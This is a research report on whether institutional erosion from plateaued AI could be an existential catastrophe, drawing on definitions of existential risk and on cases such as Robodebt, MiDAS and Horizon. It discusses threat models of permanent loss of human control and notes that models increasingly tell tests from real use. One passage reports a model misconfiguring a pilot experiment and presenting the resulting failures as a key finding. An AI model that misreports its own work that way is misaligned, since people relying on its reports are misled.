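# Whether institutional erosion from plateaued AI can be an existential catastrophe

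## The question: what happens if AI stops improving but keeps spreading

Plateaued AI is artificial intelligence whose capabilities have stopped rising, or nearly so, while its use keeps spreading. Such a plateau may not remove the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Researchers who fear that AI could cause such a catastrophe mostly have in mind systems well beyond those of 2026, so a halt in progress would seem to help. But governments, courts, firms, schools and newspapers have only begun to use existing systems, and they could keep expanding that use for decades without any further advance in the technology. If that does damage, societies might always recover, or some of the damage might become permanent.

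### Why a halt might not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the familiar AI catastrophe as fairly sudden. Capabilities jump, or many systems turn on people in a coordinated way, and machines outmanoeuvre both individuals and institutions. That requires AI strong enough to overcome organised human resistance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel was nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control for good. If AI stopped improving at that level, this kind of takeover could not begin.

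Their judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025. They warned that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation, and that testing had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Developers have released stronger systems since. If AI stopped improving in late 2026, we could therefore be less confident that a takeover was ruled out than if it had stopped a year earlier.

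Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into organisations and daily use, seems able to cause damage even if the technology stops improving. An office that relies too heavily on a mediocre program already does harm, and the total harm grows with the number of such offices and the years they continue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden jump in capability, but they still assume steady improvement until machines are the more competitive choice in almost all social functions. It is unclear how much of their argument holds without that assumption.

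The line between diffusion and improvement is a little blurry. Suppose a supplier connects an unchanged language model to an office's case files, and the office can then do more with it. This is best counted as diffusion, because the model could already have done the work if someone had given it the files. New training that lets the model do work it would previously have done badly is improvement, which a plateau rules out.

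### What erodes

In this report, an institution is an organisation or a lasting set of rules and roles through which people make decisions that bind or affect others. Examples include tax authorities, courts, universities and newspapers. Institutional erosion is a decline in an institution's ability to decide well, answer for its decisions and correct itself.

A hypothetical office that pays housing benefit adopts a scoring model, a statistical program that compares each new claim with past ones and estimates the chance that it contains an error. The office sends claims that score above 0.7 to an investigator and stops payment in the meantime. Two years later it buys a drafting assistant, a language model that summarises the file and writes the letter to the claimant. Both programs are non-agentic systems, which means they produce outputs on request and do not pursue goals over time or act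 to preserve their own position.

Nothing has necessarily gone wrong so far. The scores may catch errors that tired caseworkers missed, and clear letters help the people who get them. But suppose that investigators in earlier years looked hardest at one neighbourhood. The records will then show more errors there, the model will score new claims from there higher, and the office will keep sending investigators back to the same streets. The office then makes worse decisions about whom to investigate. It also can no longer properly answer for what it did. When a claimant asks why their payment stopped, the caseworker knows the score but not what lies behind it, and the assistant writes a fluent paragraph of reasons that nobody had in mind when the payment stopped.

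The loss of self-correction is slower and harder to see. Caseworkers who read whole files used to notice when a rule produced absurd results, and some complained to a manager, but those who read summaries notice less. After enough retirements, the office may have few people left who can tell a bad score from a good one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Neither program in the story improved at any point, and neither had any aim of its own.

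A scoring model has no aims and does nothing to resist removal. If it could contribute to a permanent loss of human control, the permanence would have to come from the people and organisations around it. The non-agentic case therefore separates the effects of institutional erosion from those of an AI working against people.

### Three places where progress might stop

How much work the benefits office could hand over depends on how capable AI is when it stops improving. Here, the office "could hand over" a task if the system does it about as well as the staff did and nobody has to redo it, whether or not the law allows the handover.

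At a tool-level plateau, even the best systems are non-agentic and can only advise, score or draft. The office could have them read files first, rank claims by risk, calculate entitlements and draft letters. A person would still have to accept the score and take any step that takes effect outside the office, such as stopping or releasing a payment or sending a letter, so every decision would have somebody's name on it. The name may not mean much, since a caseworker who approves three hundred scores a day is hardly deciding anything. Still, a manager could tell the staff to read the files themselves again, and the old practice would return within days as long as they remembered how.

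An agent-level plateau would leave the world with systems that, like those of 2026, can carry out tasks lasting hours on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The office could hand over a routine claim from beginning to end. An agent would ask for the missing payslip, check it against tax records, work out the amount, pay it and write to the claimant. The office could not hand over work that lacks a clear finish or a clear standard of success, including contested claims, families whose circumstances fit no category, the design of the rules, and judging whether the agents are doing well. The staff would shrink, perhaps by a lot, and those who stayed would set tasks, check samples and take the hard cases. People would no longer be involved in every decision, but the office could not run for long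 without people who understand claims.

At a replacement-level plateau, systems can do almost all human work without being superhuman. The office could hand over everything just listed, including handling appeals, supervising other systems and answering the auditor. People would keep only what law or choice reserves for them, such as a minister's signature or a council's vote on the budget. A capable person could still follow any single piece of the work, and no system could outthink the best human experts. But an office could run ten thousand copies overnight, producing more than any human staff could check.

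A caseworkers' strike shows how the levels differ. In a tool-level world, it stops payments at once. In an agent-level world, routine payments continue for a while, but hard cases pile up and eventually an agent fails with nobody there to repair it. In a replacement-level world, the strike doesn't disrupt any of this work.

These levels determine how much work an office could hand over to AI without the work getting worse, but an office can still hand over more than that. Even if AI plateaus at the tool level, a technician can connect the scoring model directly to the payment system, so that any score above 0.7 halts a payment before a person has looked at it. This involves no AI agent, only a bad decision about where to put a simple program. Much institutional erosion would probably consist of offices handing over more than their systems can do well, which is one reason why a low plateau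 is not necessarily safe.

### Where things stood in late 2026

AI had not visibly plateaued by June 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The leader in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored about 162. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering), the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. Scores for models without that technique rose by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change of pace to April 2024, when growth in the best score accelerated by 90%. It also found a smaller acceleration that year in a separate measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete.

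A plateau would take time to show up in such figures. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 an uncertainty range of roughly three points either way, and at 14 points a year the frontier moves about that far in a quarter. A few months without a new leader would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau. The index also combines test scores, which may stop rising before or after AI stops getting better at useful work.

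The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy run short. It considers it equally plausible that progress could continue at its recent pace, or accelerate if AI begins to speed up AI research. The law firm Trowers, in its summary of the report, lists four scenarios for 2030 that draw on OECD analysis. In one of them, capabilities plateau and reliability problems persist. Mainstream assessors therefore take plateaued AI seriously as a scenario, though the trend so far gives no particular reason to expect it.

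AI use has spread fast among individuals and much less evenly among organisations. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and uptake had been faster than for the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to the same US Census Bureau question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If capabilities had stopped improving at that point, nearly four in five firms could still have gone on to adopt AI.

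Part of the lag is ordinary slowness, but part of it comes from the systems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so the team dropped that task from the test,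 and Epoch now partly automates it.

A plateau that began at this point would be at agent level. Systems had clearly passed tool level. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Vishal Mathur, Hindustan Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. That is far longer than the "hours" in the definition of agent level. But this was a single showcase, and a software agent can run its code to see whether it works, while a benefits office has no such check for whether a decision was fair. On a test of business workflows in the same article, the best model scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

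Even by generous measures, AI was still some way short of replacement level. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter about working with AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). When he asked it to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a service for equipment sellers. But his definition covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes excludes most actual jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the Epoch exercise with six models, including the two that led the capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

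A world with only non-agentic systems is partly hypothetical, because agents already exist and a plateau would not make them disappear. But an individual office may still have only non-agentic systems, because an authority may forbid agents or never buy them. A tool-level plateau therefore describes many institutions today, even if the technology has moved beyond it.

There are three possible answers to where this could lead. Plateaued AI might do only recoverable harm, however serious, because societies eventually notice failing institutions and repair them. Erosion alone might cause a permanent loss of human control, if people also lose the abilities they need to make those repairs. Or erosion might become permanent only when combined with something else, such as a ruler who exploits the weakened institutions or a disaster they can no longer handle.

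## When a loss of human control counts as existential

A country can have unfair benefits offices and unreliable courts for decades without approaching an existential catastrophe. The threshold for that term is very high, and researchers disagree about exactly where it lies. An asteroid that wipes out humanity would qualify under every definition, but whether institutional erosion qualifies depends on the definition, because erosion is slow, may kill nobody, and may or may not be reversible.

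### What the main definitions require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in an overview by the research group Convergence Analysis. By 2013 he had changed the outcome to premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under either definition, a slow decline that kills no one qualifies if it is both permanent and drastic.

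Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes based on their relation to technological maturity, which is roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could reach. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity (extinction), survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a hopelessly flawed way (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them (subsequent ruination). A decline of institutions under plateaued AI would most naturally fall under permanent stagnation.

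The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes this as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Lock-in means that a state of affairs persists because the processes that would normally change it no longer work. The result could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. A decline that kills no one and leaves civilisation intact could only be a dystopia.

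Ord distinguishes dystopias that most people want, those that a few people force on the rest, and those that nobody wants. It is easy to imagine a small version of the last kind in hiring. Job applicants use language models to send hundreds of applications each because everyone else does, and employers filter the applications with a scoring model because no one could read them all. Both sides may hate this, but an applicant who writes ten careful letters loses out, and so does an employer who reads every application. This example is only a nuisance, but it shows how non-agentic systems could help to hold a much worse arrangement in place without a tyrant.

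Under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a permanent halt in AI progress might already count as an existential catastrophe, however well people governed themselves. Bostrom's permanent stagnation includes what he calls plateauing, where progress levels off far below technological maturity. Ord accepts that merely locking in the present state of the world could be an existential catastrophe, and he gives the irrevocable abandonment of technological progress as an example. To find out what erosion adds, we should compare two worlds with the same plateaued AI, one with eroded institutions and one with working ones. People with working institutions could still decide to resume research, or look for a good future by other means.

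### How likely and how bad the loss must be

Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use this case to show a weakness in Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, but it would still be strange not to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons as any other. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to count any event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

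Suppose, for illustration, that a future in which people keep or regain control is worth 100, a future in which they never do is worth 5, and immediate extinction is worth 0. If people have a 90% chance of keeping control, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. If institutions then erode until the chance of regaining control is only 10%, the expected value falls to 14.5, a loss of 84%. If the chance of regaining control were still 70% after the erosion, the expected value would be 71.5, a loss of only 21%. The two eroded societies could look identical at the time of the comparison.

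Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that one might set the threshold for a large enough fraction at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. The 84% loss in the invented case would therefore count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. If the remaining 10% chance of regaining control later disappeared, the expected value would fall again, from 14.5 to 5. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call that a second existential catastrophe. If people did regain control, they would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. On this definition, societies could suffer an existential catastrophe and recover from it.

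That is a little awkward for a question about permanence. Greaves prefers a definition that requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. Her reason is a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people, then dies, and life goes back to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in extinction, but it would not be permanent.

The calculation depended heavily on valuing a future without human control at 5. If such a future were mediocre but decent, and worth 60, the expected value would start at 96, and even a certain and permanent loss of control would lower it only to 60. That fall of 37.5% misses both thresholds. Convergence Analysis would put an outcome like this among "non-existential trajectory changes", where the future is permanently worse but most of humanity's potential survives. If plateaued AI's only effect were to make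 every tax office on earth slightly worse forever, that would also be a non-existential trajectory change.

The case for a figure near 5 depends on what else goes wrong when people can't correct their institutions. A society that has lost control can't fix its benefits rules, respond to a new disease, or end an injustice that it recognises a century later. Ord's examples of dystopia include worlds that forever fail to recognise some serious harm and so continue it. But a society can also drift for a long time without becoming terrible, and machines applying old rules might preserve some protections that a bad government would have removed. I can't see how to settle this from the definitions. For plateaued AI, how bad the loss would be needs its own argument, even after someone has shown that the loss would be permanent.

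The usual lists of disasters could also omit an existential catastrophe. Researchers often use "global catastrophe" to mean something that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some existential catastrophes would not count as global catastrophes, because they involve no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage.

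### Whether there has to be a decisive moment

Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this passage and rejects it for AI. She contrasts the usual decisive picture, in which a very powerful system causes an abrupt disaster, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society over time. Her accumulative scenario still ends abruptly, when some triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse, but she denies that this event must do most of the damage.

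Ord is also less strict than that phrase suggests. In passages that Convergence Analysis collects, he allows the time of the catastrophe to come well before its visible effects. For example, people might lock in a climate disaster this century that would cause human extinction only much later. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe within a hundred years includes cases in which the point of no return falls within that period, and no distinctive event has to mark that point.

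In one hypothetical case, institutions decline without collapsing. From the 2030s, governments everywhere let scoring models decide who gets benefits, who faces a tax audit and whose appeal a court hears. In 2052, the last officials who could have trained others to do this work without the models retire, and no one marks the occasion. In 2071, a scandal leads parliaments to vote to take the decisions back, but this attempt and later ones fail. Historians eventually work out that an attempt before 2052 would have succeeded.

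On Ord's account, the catastrophe happened in 2052. That seems right in one way, since people merely discovered it in 2071. Greaves discusses a similar case, "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship has permanent control but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else rationally keeps hoping. She thinks that the takeover is the catastrophe and that a later discovery would only be evidence of it. But 2052 is an odd year to call decisive. A few officials retired that year, which mattered only because of the twenty years before it. If they had stayed on until 2053, we would be calling that year decisive instead.

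Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm fits those twenty years better, but it doesn't quite fit the ending. In her scenario, a weakened society collapses. Here, nothing triggers a collapse, and benefits still arrive on time in 2071.

Greaves considers a definition that would handle such cases without a decisive event, because it compares two points in time. An existential catastrophe occurs between $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

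$$E[V,p_{t_1}] - E[V,p_{t_2}] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p_{t_1}] - E[V,p_X]\big)$$

Here $E[V,p_{t}]$ is the expected value of the future given the objective chances at time $t$, $p_X$ describes the chances if humanity went painlessly extinct, and $\alpha$ is the threshold fraction. Suppose each decade removes 20% of the remaining expected value, with extinction again worth 0 and $\alpha$ at 50%. Three decades remove 49%, just short of the threshold, and four remove 59%, so every forty-year stretch contains an existential catastrophe but no thirty-year stretch does. No single decade would seem decisive, yet after a century only 11% of the original value is left.

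So a process can count as an existential catastrophe. A sharp drop in the chance of recovery in 2052 would mark the decisive moment Ord refers to, but a gradual decline over thirty years would have no such moment. The between-times definition also needs a source for the chances. Greaves leans towards a different version, based on the evidence available to whoever is judging, partly because it is unclear which theory should supply the objective chances. No theory is good enough to give a figure for the chance that parliaments could take back the benefits system in 2071.

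Even with hindsight, the historians have weaker evidence of permanence than a long run of failed attempts to regain control suggests. The attempts may have been clumsy, or a better one may come in 2090. A claim that the loss is permanent needs a reason why people could not regain control, for example, that no one is left who could teach the work.

### Losing control and losing the way back

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break proposed AI catastrophes into chains of failures and ask what evidence each link would need. They define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently losing every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence, delegation that people could end, and a temporary loss of control don't meet this definition.

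Meaningful influence, as they use the term, requires that people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. It doesn't require them to supervise every decision or understand every machine. A minister who hasn't looked at a benefits file in years may still have plenty of this influence, and signing every file wouldn't guarantee any.

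They separate the parts with two quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much influence people have at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, by keeping their influence or getting it back, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. Nobody has a calibrated way to measure either, but the distinction is useful because either can be high while the other is low. Where people have let machines run everything but could resume control, $H_{\text{agency}}$ may be low while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is high. In the example above, officials in 2051 could still overrule the models, so $H_{\text{agency}}$ might have looked fairly high, but $Q_{\text{agency}}$ was already low if nobody was going to train successors in time.

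A low $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is only a forecast that permanent loss is likely, and people sometimes escape from situations where escape was unlikely.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show where a quiet loss of control belongs in an estimate of total risk. Let $E$ be any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment) and $C$ a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then

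$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

where $C^c$ means that no such catastrophe occurs. Kasirzadeh's collapse contributes to $P(E \cap C)$. The benefits system of 2071 contributes to $P(E \cap C^c)$, and an analyst who studies only disasters has in effect assumed that this part is zero.

The definition needs the word "realistic" because if people had to lose every conceivable means of restoring control, nothing would qualify as an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back, atom by atom. She also argues that a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1% that people might overthrow it, is still an existential catastrophe. A realistic means of restoration is therefore one with a more than negligible chance of success. There is no agreed figure for "negligible", and people seem to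 start disagreeing at around 1%.

### What it takes to regain control

Regaining control takes three capacities, and a society can lose one without losing the others. People have to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do about it. They have to coordinate with others whose help they need. They also need the skills, money, equipment and authority to carry out the plan.

A benefits caseworker who still reads whole files may notice that the scoring model keeps flagging the same streets. Colleagues, managers and perhaps a court must then agree that the problem is worth the disruption of fixing it. If they do, someone still has to assess claims while the model is off. Non-agentic systems can weaken people's ability to notice faults and, after years without practice, to do the work themselves, even though these systems aren't pursuing a goal of interfering.

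A loss in one capacity can also weaken the others. If nobody notices the faults, nobody asks for a training budget, and the skills needed for repair keep shrinking. An institution can therefore pass the point of no return well before it looks its worst, and an office that still employs a hundred people may already be unable to rebuild itself.

Three imaginary ministries illustrate what the two-part definition counts as permanent loss. For now, each represents governments everywhere, because one ministry's failure could not be existential while others could help or replace it.

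Officials at the Ministry of Housing approve every machine recommendation, but they could stop tomorrow because they have kept the staff, the manuals and the legal power to decide cases themselves. This case fails the first part of the definition, since the officials still have the practical ability to change the arrangement, even though they don't use it. An off switch alone would not be enough to show this. If the officials could switch the system off in a minute but could no longer recognise a bad recommendation, they would not know when to do so. Whether they had kept control would then depend on whether someone else, such as an auditor, a newspaper or an angry claimant, could notice the problem for them.

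The Ministry of Revenue could stop relying on AI only after ten years of retraining. During those years its officials would have very little influence over individual tax decisions, so they have lost control in a substantial sense. The loss isn't permanent if enough people who can teach remain and governments would complete the programme. If the programme had a 90% chance of surviving each year's budget, it would have only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. A later government could try again, however, so even a 35% chance makes recovery realistic. The position gets much worse if each failed attempt leaves fewer people who can teach, and the ten-year estimate would then be out of date.

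At the Ministry of Justice, officials know what is wrong and how to do the work, but they can't coordinate or act openly because anyone who tried to stop the machines would lose their job or go to prison. If the AI system is non-agentic, the threat must come from humans, perhaps a ruler who likes the verdicts or a security service that controls the building. Human control of the ministry is permanently lost only if this suppression is permanent, and it can end when a ruler dies or a security service splits. Control would probably be harder to restore next year at Justice than at Revenue, but over fifty years the prospects might be better at Justice, as long as its officials can pass on what they know.

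The Justice case also raises the question of whose control counts, since the ruler has plenty. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people for humanity to have it. A permanent world dictatorship is a standard example of an existential catastrophe, even though the dictators are human. If "human control" only meant that some human was in charge, non-agentic systems could help cause an existential catastrophe without any loss of human control. It is more useful to ask whether people in general can still shape important decisions. That question also covers a permanent dictatorship supported by simple tools.

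### Whether losing control might be good

Some people object that a peaceful loss of human influence would not be a tragedy if AIs were worthy successors. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. European aristocrats lost much of theirs with industrialisation, and most people today are glad about it, since many aristocrats stayed comfortable and far more people outside the aristocracy became better off. The objectors argue that if AIs had lives that matter morally, human influence might shrink in the same way while the world became better overall.

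Part of this is widely accepted. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the new beings have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. She adds that even AI without sentience might be an acceptable replacement if it went on to create many other beings with good lives. The opposing worry is that people might misjudge their successors. One of Ord's plausible dystopias is a world in which humans deliberately hand over to machines that can't feel anything.

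The objection has very little force for non-agentic systems. A scoring model doesn't pursue a future of its own that could go well or badly, and it won't create happy beings after people stop paying attention. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who used it to get schools, votes and better wages. But when officials follow a score instead of deciding benefit claims themselves, the power they give up may go to no one. The decisions keep following patterns in old records that no one would choose today.

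A system without goals might still have experiences, since agency and sentience are different. If it did, its welfare would matter, and people might have a duty to treat it kindly or to run more of it. But they could do so without giving up their ability to overrule its scores or claimants' right to an answer.

The objection is harder to dismiss at a replacement-level plateau, where AI can do almost all human work and people might build systems with lasting aims. Unlike a scoring model, these systems could be candidates for successors. To judge whether they were worthy, people would have to find out whether the systems have experiences and whether their aims are good. If the systems turned out not to be worthy, people would need to be able to change course. So even someone who hopes to hand over control has a reason to keep the means of regaining it until these questions are answered.

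## Bad decisions, degraded governance and lost accountability: how such harms have been corrected

Governments let computers make bad decisions about people long before language models existed, and courts and official inquiries have documented several cases in detail. These cases are probably the best available evidence on whether institutions recover from such damage. But the damage takes different forms, and repairing one may not help repair another.

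### Three harms that can occur separately

A bad decision is a wrong output that someone acted on. If a benefits office stops an honest claimant's payment because its scoring model flagged her, that is a bad decision, even if a caseworker restores the money the next morning. Degraded governance is a lasting fall in the quality of decisions. Lost accountability means nobody can explain, contest or answer for decisions.

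Suppose the office used to get 2% of claims wrong and now, with fewer staff and a cheap program, gets 4% wrong. Its letters give the true reasons, appeals work, and the minister defends the savings in parliament every year. Governance has got worse but accountability is intact, and voters may even prefer the cheaper office. Now suppose a better program cuts the errors to 1%, but nobody can say why it refused any particular claim. Decisions have improved, but accountability is lost because a tribunal has nothing to examine.

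Parliament could still reverse these harms by hiring more caseworkers or banning the opaque program, so none of them amounts to a permanent loss of control. Lost accountability is the most worrying in the long run, because people discover bad decisions and degraded governance through explanations and appeals.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* how it worked. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax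 refunds or bank accounts.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. Their tax records would show A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and claimed benefits, so the system would find 13 fortnights of undeclared income. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and most people who need benefits for part of a year don't have them. The calculation used no AI and could be done on paper.

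According to Beach, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid back A$751 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That statement came from the government that later replaced the one responsible.

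The scheme lasted over four years even though plenty of people knew what was wrong with it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government had legal advice that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A tribunal that hears appeals against official decisions rejected the method many times, but each ruling cancelled only the debt under appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several inquiries by oversight agencies failed to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission later criticised two of these agencies, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

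People could explain the decisions, and individuals could contest them, but many successful complaints did not lead to a change of policy. The policy changed only in late 2019, after victims and their lawyers took the government to the Federal Court, where the scheme's legal basis collapsed. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging.

The Royal Commission then heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Its evidence allowed the victims to reopen their case. This time they claimed misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or didn't care whether they were. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to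 victims* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

Compensation could not repair all the harm. According to the same article, the inquiry linked at least three known suicides to the scheme, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after a victim's death. Individuals have also faced little accountability. The Royal Commission referred several people for investigation. According to *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, an opinion piece in On Line Opinion, the national anti-corruption commission found that only two of those referred to it had acted corruptly, and no prosecution followed. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the anti-corruption commission for questioning its 39 witnesses in private.

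### The Dutch benefits scandal, MiDAS and Horizon

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve some machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out benefit applications for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The national data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using citizenship in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

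Most of the harm, however, came from what officials did next. Under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childminding agency. Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, write that AI falsely accused 30,000 parents of fraud. That overstates the model's role, and the number is also low, since the Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 affected parents.

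A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the tax authority, the legislature and the administrative courts, and the government resigned a month later. Compensation has taken years. The authorities had also placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care. The time those children spent in care can't be restored, though it is unclear how many of the placements resulted from the debts.

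Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. MiDAS applied fixed rules, one of which spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did over a longer period, and treated the resulting mismatch as a sign of fraud. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud without human review. The person then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest.

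The agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015, after claimants' lawyers, a university law clinic and local reporters had drawn attention to them. When it rechecked about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone, it reversed 93%. Around 40,000 people had faced false accusations. The agency refunded money and settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing on how it would handle fraud cases, but victims had to keep pursuing damages. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and a US$20 million settlement followed, after people had already lost homes or gone bankrupt.

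In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, ordinary accounting software made by Fujitsu. Faults in it made money seem to be missing from local branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover these shortfalls under their contracts, and many used their savings or borrowed from relatives. When they couldn't pay, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Its helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having the problem.

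This continued until about 2015. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that courts had convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. By then, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The magazine *Computer Weekly* had published the first victims' stories in 2009. A former sub-postmaster, Alan Bates, organised 555 claimants who won in the High Court in 2019, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Most of the others stood until Parliament overturned them by statute in 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates caused public outrage. When Williams reported, none of the executives involved had stood trial.

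The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025, after failing for years to replace it. Exposing the software's faults was not enough to get rid of it, because branches can't serve customers without an accounting system. In Australia, by contrast, the government could stop averaging incomes without interrupting anything the public needed. But courts and Parliament could clear the Post Office victims without waiting for a replacement system.

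### Generative AI in official work

The next case involved a language model, which, unlike the systems above, can write prose. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for a report that had cost the Australian government about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments and other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that its staff had used a language model. The department that commissioned the report maintained that the recommendations were still sound.

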